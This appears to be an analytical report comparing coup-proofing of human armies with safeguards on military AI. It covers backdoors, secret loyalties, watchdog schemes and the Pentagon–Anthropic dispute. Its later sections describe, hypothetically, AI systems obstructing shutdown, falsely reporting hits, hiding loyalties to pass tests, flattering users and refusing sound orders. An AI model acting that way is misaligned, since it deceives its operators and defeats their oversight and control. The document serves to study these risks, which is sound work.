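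Narang and Talmadge instead asked thirteen questions about each state that had fought an interstate war over roughly the past century. Some are matters of record, such as whether the leader is a former officer or whether the army has repressed dissent in the last five years. Others take more judgement, such as whether military training involves extensive indoctrination. They then compared the answers with who won, allowing for regime type and material capabilities. Chicago Policy Review's *Healthy Civilian-Military Affairs* summarizes the main results:

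| Feature of the military | Link with defeat |
|---|---|
| Excludes officers for reasons other than merit | About three times as likely to lose |
| Plays a large part in domestic administration | Lost at nearly three times the rate |
| Gives soldiers ideological training | No significant effect |
| Exists alongside paramilitary forces or heavily armed police | No significant effect |

Only the exclusion of officers is clear evidence that coup-proofing makes armies less effective. An army that helps run the country has less time to train, as in South Vietnam, but the ruler may have given it that job because he lacked civil servants. Governing may also make a coup easier, since it puts officers in charge of whole provinces.

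The threefold difference probably depends on a small number of armies. According to Chicago Policy Review, every military that discriminated in this way lost its war in under six months. This category must be narrower than all armies that favoured loyalists, because Iraq was promoting officers for their party ties in 1980 and then fought Iran for almost eight years without losing. With few cases, a single war can greatly change the rate of defeat. If six armies fit the description and all six lost, one different result would cut the rate from 100 to 83 percent.

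The lack of any effect from ideological training fits the record of North Vietnam and the later Red Army, but indoctrinating soldiers is different from letting a commissar veto orders.

The result for paramilitary forces is harder to reconcile with Pilster and Böhmelt's. Narang and Talmadge asked whether a state had such forces, while Pilster and Böhmelt's effective number gives more weight to large ones. Many states also keep armed police who have little to do with coups or foreign wars. Another possible explanation is that dividing an army raises its casualties without often changing who wins.

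Researchers who know how a war ended may also judge the loser's army more harshly, and many of the questions come from Talmadge's own theory. Narang and Talmadge describe their results as strong but initial support. Another team could check them by answering the same questions without knowing who won, but it would be hard to find historians who don't already know.

### A laboratory test of the ruler's choice

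Bausch (2018), in *Coup-Proofing and Military Inefficiencies*, ran an experiment that put participants in the ruler's position. Each group had a leader, who had to choose another member to command a war. The leader could pick the general most likely to win or a less able but more loyal one. In some groups, the general could attempt a coup. In others, the members elected their leader, and in the rest, the leader faced no risk of losing office.

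A leader ousted in a coup paid a penalty but kept any earnings from the war. A general whose coup failed lost the bonus for commanding, while one whose coup succeeded kept it and became the leader. Everyone in the group shared equally in the result of the war, and a leader could not lose office because of a defeat.

Bausch found that participants acting as leaders were more likely to choose loyal commanders when coups were possible. In a version of the experiment where generals gained skill from each war they fought, the possibility of a coup also made leaders more likely to rotate them. Rotation kept any one general from becoming too powerful, but it wasted experience. Participants gave up some of the group's chance of winning to protect their own position.

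This choice was easier in the experiment because even a losing group received some money and the leader had only a coup to fear. But the groups fought a war in every round, which gave leaders more reason to pick a good general than a real ruler has in peacetime.

The result challenges McMahon and Slantchev's claim that rulers needn't choose between loyal and competent generals, because participants who knew the danger they faced still preferred weaker commanders. However, in their model, a ruler can make an able general safer by giving him a smaller army, whereas the experiment was about choosing and rotating commanders.

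The players were not always so calculating. Whether generals attempted a coup had little to do with how likely it was to succeed. Leaders also seem to have become less willing to reappoint a general from their own side who had betrayed them.

The experiment can't show how much coup-proofing weakens an army, because Bausch set the amount in the rules. It does show that people will accept a weaker army when they alone bear the risk of a coup and everyone shares the loss from defeat. The participants were playing for modest sums of money. A real ruler may lose his life in a coup, which should make him more cautious, but he may also have much more to lose from an invasion.

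### Differences within one army

A single score for each country hides differences between its units. *Capital gains* (2026) argues that counterbalancing changes how sharply government troops' effectiveness declines with distance from the capital.

Earlier cases suggest that coup-proofing could make the decline with distance steeper or gentler. Keeping elite units close to the palace, as Mobutu and Maliki did, leaves weaker troops to fight on the frontier and makes the decline steeper. Relaxing controls on distant units, as South Vietnam did with its 1st Division, makes the decline gentler and may even reverse it. If both happen in different countries, coup-proofing could greatly affect where an army fights well while having a smaller effect on how well it fights on average.

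### Rich armies and poor ones

Wealth is the most obvious alternative explanation for why coup-proofed armies do worse. In *Economic Development and Military Effectiveness*, Beckley (2010) studied hundreds of battles between 1898 and 1987 and found that the more developed side consistently outfought the poorer one, soldier for soldier. Once he accounted for development, culture and human capital no longer made a significant difference, and democracy seemed to make armies fight worse.

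Richer states can build better equipment and keep it running. In 1991, American tanks could destroy Iraq's Soviet-designed T-72s from 3,700 metres, while some Iraqi rounds failed to damage American tanks from less than 500 metres. Richer states can also afford more training. The engines of Soviet T-62 tanks reportedly wore out after 500 hours or less, so the Soviet military kept much of its equipment in storage and used it only once or twice a year, for special exercises. An outside observer could easily mistake such limited training for a precaution against coups.

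Developed states also have fewer coups, so poverty could cause both coup-proofing and poor fighting. Suppose that coup-proofing has no effect on losses, and that poor states' armies lose two soldiers for each enemy they kill while rich states' armies lose one. If half of all states are poor, and 80 percent of the poor states and 20 percent of the rich ones practise coup-proofing, then coup-proofed armies will lose 1.8 soldiers per enemy killed on average, and the others 1.2. A study that ignored wealth would make coup-proofing appear to raise the loss rate by 50 percent.

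Narang and Talmadge control for material capabilities, but this addresses Beckley's argument only if their measure captures wealth per person. The standard index of material strength mostly reflects a country's size. In 1850 Britain's economy was half as large as India's, but its income per person was four times as high, and Beckley argues that this higher income per person explains Britain's military superiority.

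Beckley also doubts that victory and defeat are a fair measure of military power. States tend to avoid wars they are sure to lose, so the wars that break out are often between sides roughly matched in strength or resolve, and the result may be largely chance. A defeat therefore doesn't always mean that the army was bad. But random results would normally make a link between coup-proofing and defeat harder to detect, not create one, so the objection doesn't explain the difference that Narang and Talmadge found.

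Coup-proofing may also be a weakness that opponents and allies overlook. In January 2014 Barack Obama compared Islamic State to a junior varsity team. Powell points out that every quantitative measure of military capability would have supported that view of its chances against Iraq's army. Yet that June, Iraqi soldiers fled from a much smaller Islamic State force. Their collapse shows how misleading a count of resources can be, though a single case with several causes can't refute Beckley's results from hundreds of battles.

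Beckley's theory is also compatible with coup-proofing making armies less effective. He argues that development helps an army partly because prosperous states have fewer internal conflicts, and so less reason to weaken their own forces. If so, wealth improves fighting partly by making coup-proofing less necessary. His findings about democracy and culture don't show that an army can promote loyalists without losing effectiveness.

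Poverty may explain much of the difference between armies around the world, but it can't explain all of it. The best evidence comes from comparisons within a single country. South Vietnam's 1st Division did much better than the rest of the army, though both belonged to the same poor state. Iraqi units did much better in 1988 than in 1986, though Iraq had not become a developed country in between.

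### Who coup-proofs, and which wars they fight

Talmadge argues that rulers adopt coup-proofing in response to the threats they face. Compared with an equally wealthy but more stable state, a divided state with a weak government may therefore have more disloyal officers, more coup-proofing and soldiers who are less willing to fight for it. Its army could lose because of those divisions even if the ruler did nothing to prevent a coup.

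Losing a war can also make a ruler fear a coup. Officers may blame him for the defeat, and he may respond by tightening his control over them. A study that records his measures only after the war would then treat an effect of defeat as its cause. Recording them before the war avoids this error, but deeper, long-standing divisions could still explain both the measures and the defeat.

Other biases make coup-proofing look less harmful than it is. If McMahon and Slantchev are right that a serious, well-understood threat keeps an army loyal, rulers with the strongest enemies may restrict their armies least. Those enemies would inflict heavy casualties, which would narrow the measured gap between restricted and unrestricted armies.

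The measured loss also depends on which wars these armies fight. Leaders who fear a coup may start a conflict abroad to divert attention from problems at home. Powell (2014), in *Regime vulnerability and the diversionary threat of force*, argues that counterbalancing makes such conflicts less attractive because it lowers the risk of a coup and also weakens the army. Sudduth reports his finding, from worldwide data for 1962–2000, that the link between coup risk and starting conflicts weakens as counterbalancing increases. The war record of leaders who counterbalance will overstate their armies' effectiveness if they still fight when they expect an easy win, and understate it if they fight mainly when a stronger neighbour attacks them.

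Sudduth also describes research suggesting that leaders of coup-proofed regimes face few consequences at home when they lose a war. Some may therefore enter wars that a more vulnerable leader would avoid. Their defeats would be due partly to bad judgement, even if their soldiers fought as well as any others.

Long wars cause another problem, because rulers may change their controls during the fighting. Talmadge and Piplani's finding that coups become less likely in long wars suggests that some rulers can risk doing so. A data set that described Iraq only as it was in 1980 would count the victories of 1988 as successes for a heavily coup-proofed army, although the units that won them had undergone two years of reform.

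These biases point in different directions, and there is no good way to add them up. A larger sample wouldn't remove them. Researchers would learn more by following the same armies over time and comparing units that face similar enemies under different rules.

### Protection from other weapons and allies

Brown, Fariss and McMahon (2016) argue in *Recouping after Coup-Proofing* that leaders who have coup-proofed their armies compensate for the resulting weakness by pursuing chemical, biological or nuclear weapons and by forming alliances. They found support for this in worldwide data from 1970 to 2001. During the war with Iran, for example, Saddam feared that enlarging his conventional army would endanger his regime, and Iraq used chemical weapons to make up for its weakness.

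These substitutes appeal to a ruler who fears his officers because nuclear missiles and treaties with foreign powers are of little use in a coup. Plotters need loyal infantry nearby to seize the palace.

Alliances could also lead to coup-proofing rather than result from it, since a ruler with a powerful protector can divide his own army with less risk. The data on weapons are uncertain because governments hide their programmes. For example, some lists of states that sought chemical weapons include Peru, but experts can't confirm that it did.

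If Brown and colleagues are right, the damage coup-proofing does to an army doesn't reliably show how much it harms a country's security. Sudduth concludes that the outlook for coup-prone states may be less dire than the conventional view implies. Compensation can also distort the casualty studies, because gas or imported weapons can reduce an army's losses, as they probably did for Iraq in 1988.

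Nuclear weapons and allies protect a ruler only partly. The weapons may deter an invasion, but they can't hold a town against rebels, and an ally may decide not to help. A ruler who relies on either depends less on his own officers but takes on these other risks.

### How much confidence the average deserves

Coup-proofing very probably makes armies worse at conventional war on average. The studies of casualties and defeats use different measures and have different weaknesses, so a single mistake is unlikely to explain both results. Poverty and weak government could explain part of each result, but they don't explain the improvements in Iraq or the differences between units in South Vietnam.

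The size of the average loss is much less certain. Researchers can't convert attackers killed per defender into the chance of losing a war. Narang and Talmadge found a threefold difference in the chance of defeat between armies that excluded officers and armies that didn't. But a ruler who ended the exclusion would still have the same economy, neighbours and domestic conflicts, so he shouldn't expect his chance of defeat to fall by two thirds.

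An average across all coup-proofing measures would also be misleading, because some seem to weaken an army much more than others. It would probably overstate the harm from teaching soldiers party doctrine and understate the harm from refusing to promote good officers.

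## How a disloyal AI system differs from a disloyal officer

Coup-proofing does much of its damage by making officers fearful and cautious. A military AI system has no career or family to protect, and its operators can copy it, test it and examine its inner workings. Measures that keep it obedient might therefore reduce fighting power less than coup-proofing does. But an enemy who corrupts one widely used model may corrupt every unit that depends on it.

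No published study appears to apply the research on coup-proofing to military AI. The closest works use the term for a different problem or discuss how AI could help someone seize power. Any comparison between a disloyal system and a disloyal officer is therefore mostly inference.

### Three ways a system can fail its state

A backdoor is hidden behaviour that someone plants in an AI model to appear only when a particular trigger is present. An enemy might corrupt a targeting model so that it ignores any vehicle with a certain marking. The model would work normally in trials, because no vehicle there would carry the marking.

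A secret loyalty is an undisclosed disposition, deliberately put into an AI model, to advance a particular actor's interests. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, a 2026 position paper, calls this actor the principal and gives a hostile state and an AI company executive as examples. Unlike a backdoor, which usually links a trigger to one fixed action, a secretly loyal model may work out for itself how to help its principal. The loyalty could also stay inactive until the model receives a signal.

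A system can also end up with goals that nobody intended. If developers train a drone controller to maximize the number of hits it reports, it might learn to report hits that never happened. A more capable system might obstruct operators who try to switch it off, if being switched off would keep it from reaching its goal.

| | Backdoor | Secret loyalty | Unintended goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who causes it | An enemy who tampers with the model | A person or faction that wants hidden control | Nobody on purpose |
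| When it appears | When the trigger is present | On a signal, or when the model finds an opportunity | When the goals conflict with orders |
| Closest human counterpart | A saboteur waiting for a signal | An officer secretly working for a plotter | An officer corps with interests of its own |

According to the position paper, researchers can already train simple secret loyalties into models that anyone can download, and outside testers who can't see inside those models fail to detect them. But *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a study by the research organization Forethought of how a small group could use AI to seize power, says that corrupting a leading company's main model without anyone noticing would be very difficult. It predicts that this will become much easier once AI systems do most AI development, because fewer people will be watching.

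### Capable systems and dangerous ones

In Talmadge's theory, able officers are dangerous because the skills that win battles also help to organize plots. Capability is dangerous for the same reason in AI systems with a broad secret loyalty or goals of their own. Forethought notes that developers can already train AI systems to deceive users about their intentions, but that this deception is basic and easy to discover. A more advanced system could hide its loyalty much better and do more for its principal once it acted.

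The link between a system's skill and the danger it poses is weaker for backdoors, which need very little skill. If an air-defence system ignores approaching bombers whenever its trigger is present, its performance the rest of the time hardly matters. The danger depends on what the system controls. A state would gain little safety by buying a less capable system, but it could gain a lot by having a separate radar check the same airspace.

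Ability can also tempt a human subordinate to rebel, as it does the vizier in Egorov and Sonin's paper. But someone has to plant a backdoor in an AI model, and the model's ability doesn't create one.

The best counter-argument is that armies will use the most capable models widely and trust them with more, so corrupting one will be worth more effort to an attacker. More capable models may therefore be more dangerous. But a state can keep a capable model and limit its authority, much as the ruler in McMahon and Slantchev's analysis limits an able general's resources. This works better with software than with a general, because software doesn't attract a personal following.

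### Copies don't need to conspire

Human plotters have to recruit one another, but identical copies of a compromised model share a flaw from the start and can all act on the same trigger without communicating.

Bans on contact like those in South Vietnam would give a state little protection against disloyal AI systems that are copies of one model, and they would still stop units from sharing information about the enemy.

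Using different models offers more protection. Suppose each model an army might buy has an independent 10 percent chance of being compromised, and a plotter needs three of the army's five units to seize the capital.

| | At least one unit compromised | At least three units compromised |
|---|---|---|
| All five units use the same model | 10% | 10% |
| Each unit uses a different model | 41% | 0.9% |

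Using several AI models instead of one makes a successful coup much less likely, but raises the chance that some part of the army is compromised. A government that mainly fears a coup should therefore use several models. But if a single compromised unit could give away the war plans, the government has a reason to use one model and check it very thoroughly.

These figures depend on the models being independent. Forethought points out that buying from several manufacturers doesn't make the models independent if the manufacturers all design their products with AI from the same company. Systems designed in a hurry may also reuse the same software, so a hacker who finds a few weaknesses could take over most of them. He might not need most of them, since a few battalions have been enough for a coup in the past when plotters could keep other forces from intervening.

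Coordination still matters for AI systems that separately acquire their own goals, because they may have to cooperate to achieve them. *Safety Cases* (2024), a paper on how developers could justify claims that advanced AI is safe, briefly discusses this under the heading "Coup-proofing". Some AI systems would act as "watchdogs" over others. Developers would reward a watchdog for convincing evidence that another system, including another watchdog, had attempted something unacceptable, and punish it for invalid reports. They would also train the systems to have different goals and arrange their work so that many would have to cooperate to do serious harm.

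This resembles the overlapping security agencies in Iraq and Syria, but the paper isn't about armies or how well they fight. It rates the method as highly practical but only moderately strong. Developers must predict how the systems respond to incentives, and they may be unable to do so if someone has secretly trained a watchdog to protect his own agents. A watchdog built from the same model as the systems it watches could also have the same flaw.

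### Fear, caution and flattery

A purge frightens the officers who survive it and makes them more timid. This effect largely disappears with AI models, because a state could withdraw every model it distrusted without frightening the others.

Training can produce similar caution in a model, though. If developers penalize a model heavily for acting without permission, it may keep asking for permission or refuse sound orders. Forethought warns that overly cautious rules for AI could greatly reduce productivity. But developers can measure how often a model refuses sound orders and retrain it, while a ruler has no comparable way to restore his officers' willingness to act.

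A model may also hide bad news without fear of punishment. Sycophancy is the tendency of AI models to tell users what they want to hear, and people can encourage it by rewarding the answers they like. *China’s military warned against ‘dangers of AI sycophancy’ on the battlefield* (Liu, 2026) reports that *PLA Daily* called for action against the "severe threat" of models altering facts to match users' biases. Such a model could mislead a commander in much the same way as subordinates who are afraid to report bad news.

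The strongest objection is that frightened people still supply much of the information that military AI uses. *China's Military Says AI Can't Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That* (Lim, 2026) argues that purges will corrupt this information. Suppose ten brigades have 100 vehicles each, and each brigade reports that 90 are ready when only 60 are. A planning system that relies on these reports will plan an attack with 900 vehicles, 300 of which aren't ready. The false figure may also seem more trustworthy coming from the system than from a general.

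This affects some systems much more than others. As Lim notes, software that finds targets in images or tracks submarines works mainly from sensor data, which isn't distorted to please anyone. Tools that use readiness reports, logistics data and personnel records are directly exposed to that distortion.

China's leaders know that units fake their results. Disciplinary rules issued at the end of 2025 warn against "false war-preparedness" and "fabricated training results". Lim searched about 57,000 *PLA Daily* articles and found some 340 that link AI to the quality of its data. None mentions that officers under political pressure might be feeding the AI false reports. The newspaper belongs to the Central Military Commission, so its writers may understand the problem but be unable to write about it. Lim has no direct evidence that false reports have damaged a Chinese AI system, but the mechanism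 is plausible, and Saddam's commanders hid defeats under similar political pressure.

### Thousands of loyalty tests

A ruler can't test a general's loyalty by repeatedly inviting him to join fake conspiracies, because the general would soon catch on and might resent it enough to join a real one. But developers can run an AI model through thousands of simulated coups before the army deploys it, returning it to its original state each time.

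Rulers restrict even loyal officers because they cannot reliably tell which ones are disloyal. A state that can measure the loyalty of its AI systems has less need to restrict them all. If a model misbehaves in 1 percent of situations like those in the tests, the chance that 300 independent tests all miss it is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 percent. After 1,000 tests, the chance is less than 0.01 percent.

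The calculation fails if the behaviour never appears in tests. If a model's backdoor responds to a marking that the testers don't know about, the model will pass however many trials they run. Forethought warns that secretly loyal systems could also put a lot of effort into passing safety tests. Repeated trials therefore work best for finding unintended goals in fairly simple systems, where nobody has hidden the flaw and the system can't recognize a test. They are much less likely to find a flaw hidden by a skilled enemy.

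Forethought wants independent auditors to have access to a model's internal workings, its training data and the code that produced it. With that access, an auditor can examine the model itself instead of relying on informers, although current methods may not reveal how the model will behave.

Operators can also check that a model hasn't changed. An officer who is loyal today may join a plot next year after missing a promotion. A model's behaviour depends on a large set of numbers called weights, and developers can store a digital fingerprint of the weights and later check that they still match it. If someone corrupted the model before developers took the fingerprint, the check will only confirm that the corrupted version hasn't changed. An unchanged model can also act differently when it receives different information or instructions.

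### Protecting the ruler or the state

Coup-proofing protects the ruler largely at the state's expense. Safeguards against an enemy's backdoor in military AI serve both the ruler and the state, because an army that an enemy can switch off at the start of a war isn't effective, however well it performs in exercises.

Suppose the enemy has a 10 percent chance of compromising an AI-controlled force. If the force wins 70 percent of its battles when uncompromised and none when compromised, its overall chance of winning is 63 percent. Now suppose a safeguard slows the force slightly, cutting the 70 percent to 67, but reduces the chance of compromise to 1 percent. The overall chance of winning rises to about 66 percent, so the safeguard makes the force more effective despite slowing it.

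The most important difference is probably that checking an AI model for backdoors protects the state from foreign enemies as well as protecting the government from a disloyal system. Restricting an officer's training protects the ruler from him but usually does nothing against a foreign enemy. With AI, a government therefore has much less reason to accept a weaker army for the sake of its own safety.

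The counter-argument is that someone has to decide what counts as disloyalty. A ruler might treat a system as disloyal because it refuses an illegal order, and then remove the safeguard that protects the state from him. The government's security also differs from the country's when a system is secretly loyal to a domestic faction, because stopping that faction may save the government without making the country any safer from invasion.

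### A ruler who no longer needs officers

Obedient AI could also free a ruler from the problem that coup-proofing tries to manage. Forethought argues that even dictators depend on soldiers and officials who can refuse to cooperate, and that advanced AI systems loyal to a single leader could replace them. Autonomous weapons could then carry out a coup that no human soldiers would support. The leader wouldn't have to hide this loyalty, since a head of state can claim that the systems should obey him because he is commander-in-chief.

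In one of Forethought's scenarios, tension is rising between two powers. The army buys robots to replace soldiers and is under pressure to deploy them quickly. The developers train the robots to follow both the law and the head of state, but nobody settles which should come first. When the head of state gives an illegal order, some of the robots obey.

Forethought assumes AI far more capable than any that existed in April 2025, able to surpass the best human experts in fields such as strategy and weapons development. It also assumes that armies will let such systems use force on their own. Forethought expects military competition to push armies towards this, though it accepts that they will be cautious.

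A ruler might benefit long before machines replace every soldier. Roff (2016), in *Autonomous weapons and incentives for oppression*, urged people debating these weapons to consider their use at home as well as in war. A reader commented that less advanced autonomous weapons could reduce the number of loyal troops a regime needs. If machines did the work of nine soldiers in ten, a community of about 7,000 could supply a division, instead of the 70,000 Quinlivan calculated. A ruler with a very small base could then field a large, trusted army, which Saddam's tribe was too small to supply.

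If such an army were perfectly obedient, the ruler would no longer have to trade competence for loyalty. In the made-up example, the coup danger *k* would be zero, and he would want the most capable army at any level of foreign threat. His citizens would lose some protection, because soldiers could no longer stand aside during an uprising.

But the ruler would still depend on the people who build, update and repair the systems. Forethought considers leaders of AI companies the people most likely to insert secret loyalties. Part of the guardianship dilemma would then concern suppliers rather than soldiers. A ruler who distrusted the best AI company might buy worse systems from one he controlled, giving up military effectiveness for loyalty as rulers have done when choosing generals.

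Some human disobedience is also valuable to the state. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) says human control has helped prevent nuclear war and asks whether AI systems in charge of dangerous weapons could permit the same kind of disobedience. According to Forethought, today's military AI only follows instructions, and its human operators are responsible for keeping its actions legal. A system that could refuse illegal orders would have to judge what is legal, perhaps during a constitutional crisis when courts and ministers disagree. It might also refuse a lawful order because an enemy had fed it false information.

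### Forethought's remedies

Forethought recommends that AI systems follow the law and refuse to help anyone insert secret loyalties. It suggests, more tentatively, that fully autonomous weapons should never fire on a country's own citizens. Several of its other proposals closely resemble ways of controlling human armies.

| Proposal | What it is meant to prevent | Closest measure in human armies |
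|---|---|---|
| Buy military AI from several independent providers | One provider controls the whole force | Counterbalancing |
| Put small groups of weapons under separate junior officers | One leader commands enough weapons for a coup | Divided chains of command |
| Require several people to approve orders to large groups of weapons | One leader uses them illegally | Dual command |
| Audit models and their training for secret loyalties | A hidden principal takes control | Surveillance of officers |
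| Install a remote off-switch that works independently of the model | A coup that has already begun | Control over ammunition, as in Gaddafi's Libya |

Requiring several people to approve orders to a military AI system resembles older forms of coup-proofing, so it could bring back some of the same problems. Three approvals take longer than one, whether the order goes to a regiment or a swarm of drones. But Forethought suggests requiring more approvals for larger changes in strategic objectives. Routine tactical orders could then go ahead without delay, which would avoid the worst feature of Soviet dual command.

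An enemy who learned how to use the off-switch could disable the army as effectively as with a planted backdoor. A separate switch for each unit would limit the damage but make it slower to stop a coup that involved every unit.

Forethought discusses the drawbacks of security measures mainly in terms of lost productivity, not lost fighting power. It says that many measures could slow developers down, and calls for research into measures that slow them less, because leaders will find those harder to abandon. Its analysis of remedies is specific to democracies. This seriously limits any comparison with coup-proofing, because the dictators who use coup-proofing most would be unlikely to install safeguards against themselves.

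### AI and doubtful officers in China

China's leaders are removing senior officers while investing heavily in military AI, and some analysts see a connection. *China’s Military AI Wish List*, a report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says that the PLA views decision-support systems as a way to compensate for perceived weaknesses in its officer corps. These systems analyse information and suggest courses of action to commanders. In *China’s AI Arsenal* (2026), published in Foreign Affairs, Sam Bresnick, Emelia Probasco and Cole McFaul add that China's leaders don't trust the army's chain of command. The National Bureau of Asian Research's *AI and the PLA’s New Revolution in Military Affairs* suggests that, if corruption persists among senior officers, the leadership could turn to AI-enabled command to overcome potential disloyalty.

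A government's purchase of such systems doesn't show why it wants them. The United States is developing many similar tools for reasons that have nothing to do with preventing coups. In China's case, CSET studied procurement requests from 2023 and 2024, before the country's leaders removed He Weidong, Miao Hua, Zhang Youxia and Liu Zhenli. Those removals can't have prompted the requests, although the leaders may already have doubted their officers.

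Chinese military writing gives little support to replacing commanders with AI. Lim found that *PLA Daily* articles consistently say AI should process information and offer options while a human commander makes the final decision, because only a human can bear responsibility for war. The number of articles saying this rose from 45 in 2018 to 153 in 2025, but much of the increase reflects growing interest in AI, since articles mentioning it rose from 967 to 2,513 over the same period.

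The newspaper justifies human command in military terms more than 20 times as often as in terms of party control. This could mean that professional officers are defending their position against both machines and political interference. Lim cautions that the two kinds of argument overlap in China and that the keyword counts measure language, not motives. An official newspaper also can't show what Xi privately intends.

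Lim nevertheless suspects that Xi is counting on AI to make up for the commanders he has removed. AI could more plausibly compensate for their replacements' inexperience than for disloyalty. A decision-support system might help a newly promoted general plan a landing, but it would be just as useful to him if he were planning a coup. To protect Xi from a disloyal general, AI would have to take over some of the general's authority or monitor how he used it, and *PLA Daily* still insists that the authority belongs to the commander.

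## What safeguards on military AI cost in performance

Safeguards on military AI can reduce accuracy, take time, cost money or prevent the use of the best available model. The most careful measurements come from laboratories and civilian software, while figures from armed forces are mostly estimates by people with a stake in the answer.

Safeguards vary widely in how much they reduce performance. In one experiment, disabling a backdoor lowered accuracy by only 0.4 percentage points. But if an operator has to approve every shot against a large missile attack, two missiles in five could get through.

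### Rejecting a capable model

A state that distrusts a supplier can refuse to use its model, as the Pentagon did in 2026 with Anthropic, the American company that makes Claude.

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude since 2024. The company's terms for military customers barred mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued an AI strategy for the Department of War, the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department, and ordered officials to write "any lawful use" into every AI contract. Anthropic refused to drop its two restrictions. On 27 February President Donald Trump told all federal agencies to stop using its products, and on 3 March Hegseth formally designated the company a supply chain risk. Apparently no American company had received that label before, according to CBS News'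 *Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology*.

Emil Michael, the Pentagon's head of research and engineering, made the official case in a four-page memo. He wrote that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation and that the model could contain hidden biases or backdoors, and he accused the company of wanting a part in approving operations. He later said Anthropic's leaders had told the Pentagon to call them in real time if it needed an exception to a restriction. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute argues more broadly in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (2026) that a supplier who reserves control over lawful military uses creates uncertainty in operations.

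Anthropic replied that Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous killing, and that surveillance law didn't anticipate what AI can do. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions, and offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. The company also gave evidence that it can't see the military's prompts, and can't change or shut down a model once the military has deployed it. Anthropic therefore had no technical means of enforcing the two restrictions, which existed only in the contract.

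Two courts have reached different conclusions under different laws. In its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the federal district court in northern California found on 27 August that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for the company's criticism. By then the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque. The court added that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier.

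On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the other law by two votes to one. The majority accepted that Anthropic might have "noble intentions" but judged the company by what it does, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The evidence included Claude's refusal to answer researchers at one agency, according to the law firm Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). The California court had given little weight to what appears to be the same episode, because the agency was using the commercial version of Claude and Anthropic had worked promptly to fix the problem. The dissenting judge in Washington thought that this law, too, required malicious intent.

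The case isn't over. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear it (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse predicted that the court would probably agree to rehear the case (Morse 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

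The Pentagon's fear of remote sabotage has little support in the court record. Its fear that a model may refuse a task in combat is more plausible, and a refusal could get people killed even if the supplier is honest. But the Pentagon tests each new Claude model before approving it for operations, so it has a chance to find such refusals in advance.

The dispute only partly resembles promotion by loyalty. Anthropic stated its restrictions openly, whereas rulers usually worry about disloyalty that officers conceal. Both sides could also claim to be guarding the state, since the Pentagon wanted to stop a private company from limiting its operations and Anthropic wanted to stop a government from misusing a powerful tool.

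### What the switch cost

In *Hegseth wants Pentagon to dump Claude* (2026), a March Reuters report in Military Times, several users said they considered Claude better than its rivals. Some staff had gone back to searching data by hand in Excel, and developers stood to lose the software agents they had built. Joe Saunders, the head of a defence contractor, said certifying a replacement for an existing system could take 12 to 18 months. Palantir would also have to rebuild parts of Maven, the military's main platform for intelligence analysis and targeting.

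Michael described a much easier transition in September. In *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, Vincent (2026) quotes him as saying that about 90 percent of the work had moved and that Maven had switched months earlier. He said Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" and found xAI's Grok far faster.

These accounts conflict, and neither source is neutral. Contractors and staff had built their work around Claude, while Michael had helped to remove it. On 5 October an official told the BBC that the Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's products, more than five weeks after Hegseth's original deadline. MyJoyOnline's *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told* reports that, according to people familiar with the matter, Claude was still in use the week before, including within Maven and in operations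 against Iran. The Pentagon therefore spent months of war using a supplier it called a threat, much as Saddam kept able commanders until he no longer needed them.

One official told Vincent that 20 minutes of work with Claude at home was as productive as four hours on government systems. The official blamed the government platform, which didn't let users build agents or connect the model to their email, so the comparison doesn't measure what the military lost by rejecting Claude.

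The lasting loss in performance from excluding a supplier depends on how good the remaining models are. Suppose four suppliers offer models whose ability runs from 0 to 1, with every score equally likely. The best of the four averages 0.80. Excluding one supplier at random lowers that average to 0.75, while excluding the best lowers it to 0.60. Even this loss may be brief, because suppliers often overtake one another. Michael called it a mistake to have relied on any single model.

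The Pentagon has not published any test comparing military performance before and after the switch. The evidence shows months of extra work and some lost productivity, but it does not show whether American forces fought any worse.

### Hardening a model

A state can also keep a model and make it harder to fool. Adversarial training does this by adding images or other inputs altered to cause mistakes to the model's training data. Changing a few pixels, for example, might make a model mistake a tank for a truck. The closest human counterpart to adversarial training is teaching soldiers to recognize enemy deception, which is ordinary training rather than coup-proofing.

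*Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Madry, Makelov and colleagues, 2018) measured how much performance models lose when they are made resistant to adversarial attacks, using a standard set of small photographs in ten categories. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) reported much better results on the same set with a larger network and many more training images.

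| Model | Accuracy on ordinary images | Accuracy on altered images |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, 2018 | 95.2% | 3.5% |
| Adversarial training, 2018 | 87.3% | 45.8% |
| Adversarial training, 2024 | about 94% | about 74% |

The loss in ordinary accuracy fell from about 8 points to between 1 and 2, though the comparison is rough because the two studies used different attacks. Much of the trade-off was now in extra computing rather than lost accuracy.

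Hardening is worthwhile only if the enemy alters enough of the model's input images. The hardened model is more accurate overall once about 16 percent of images are altered, using the 2018 figures, or about 2 percent, using the 2024 figures. An enemy who knows how to fool a targeting model would probably try to exceed either share, so an army that skipped hardening to gain a point or two of accuracy would be making a poor choice.

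These tests used tiny pictures of cats, ships and aeroplanes. A battlefield model must handle smoke, camouflage and several kinds of sensor, and its loss in performance could be larger or smaller.

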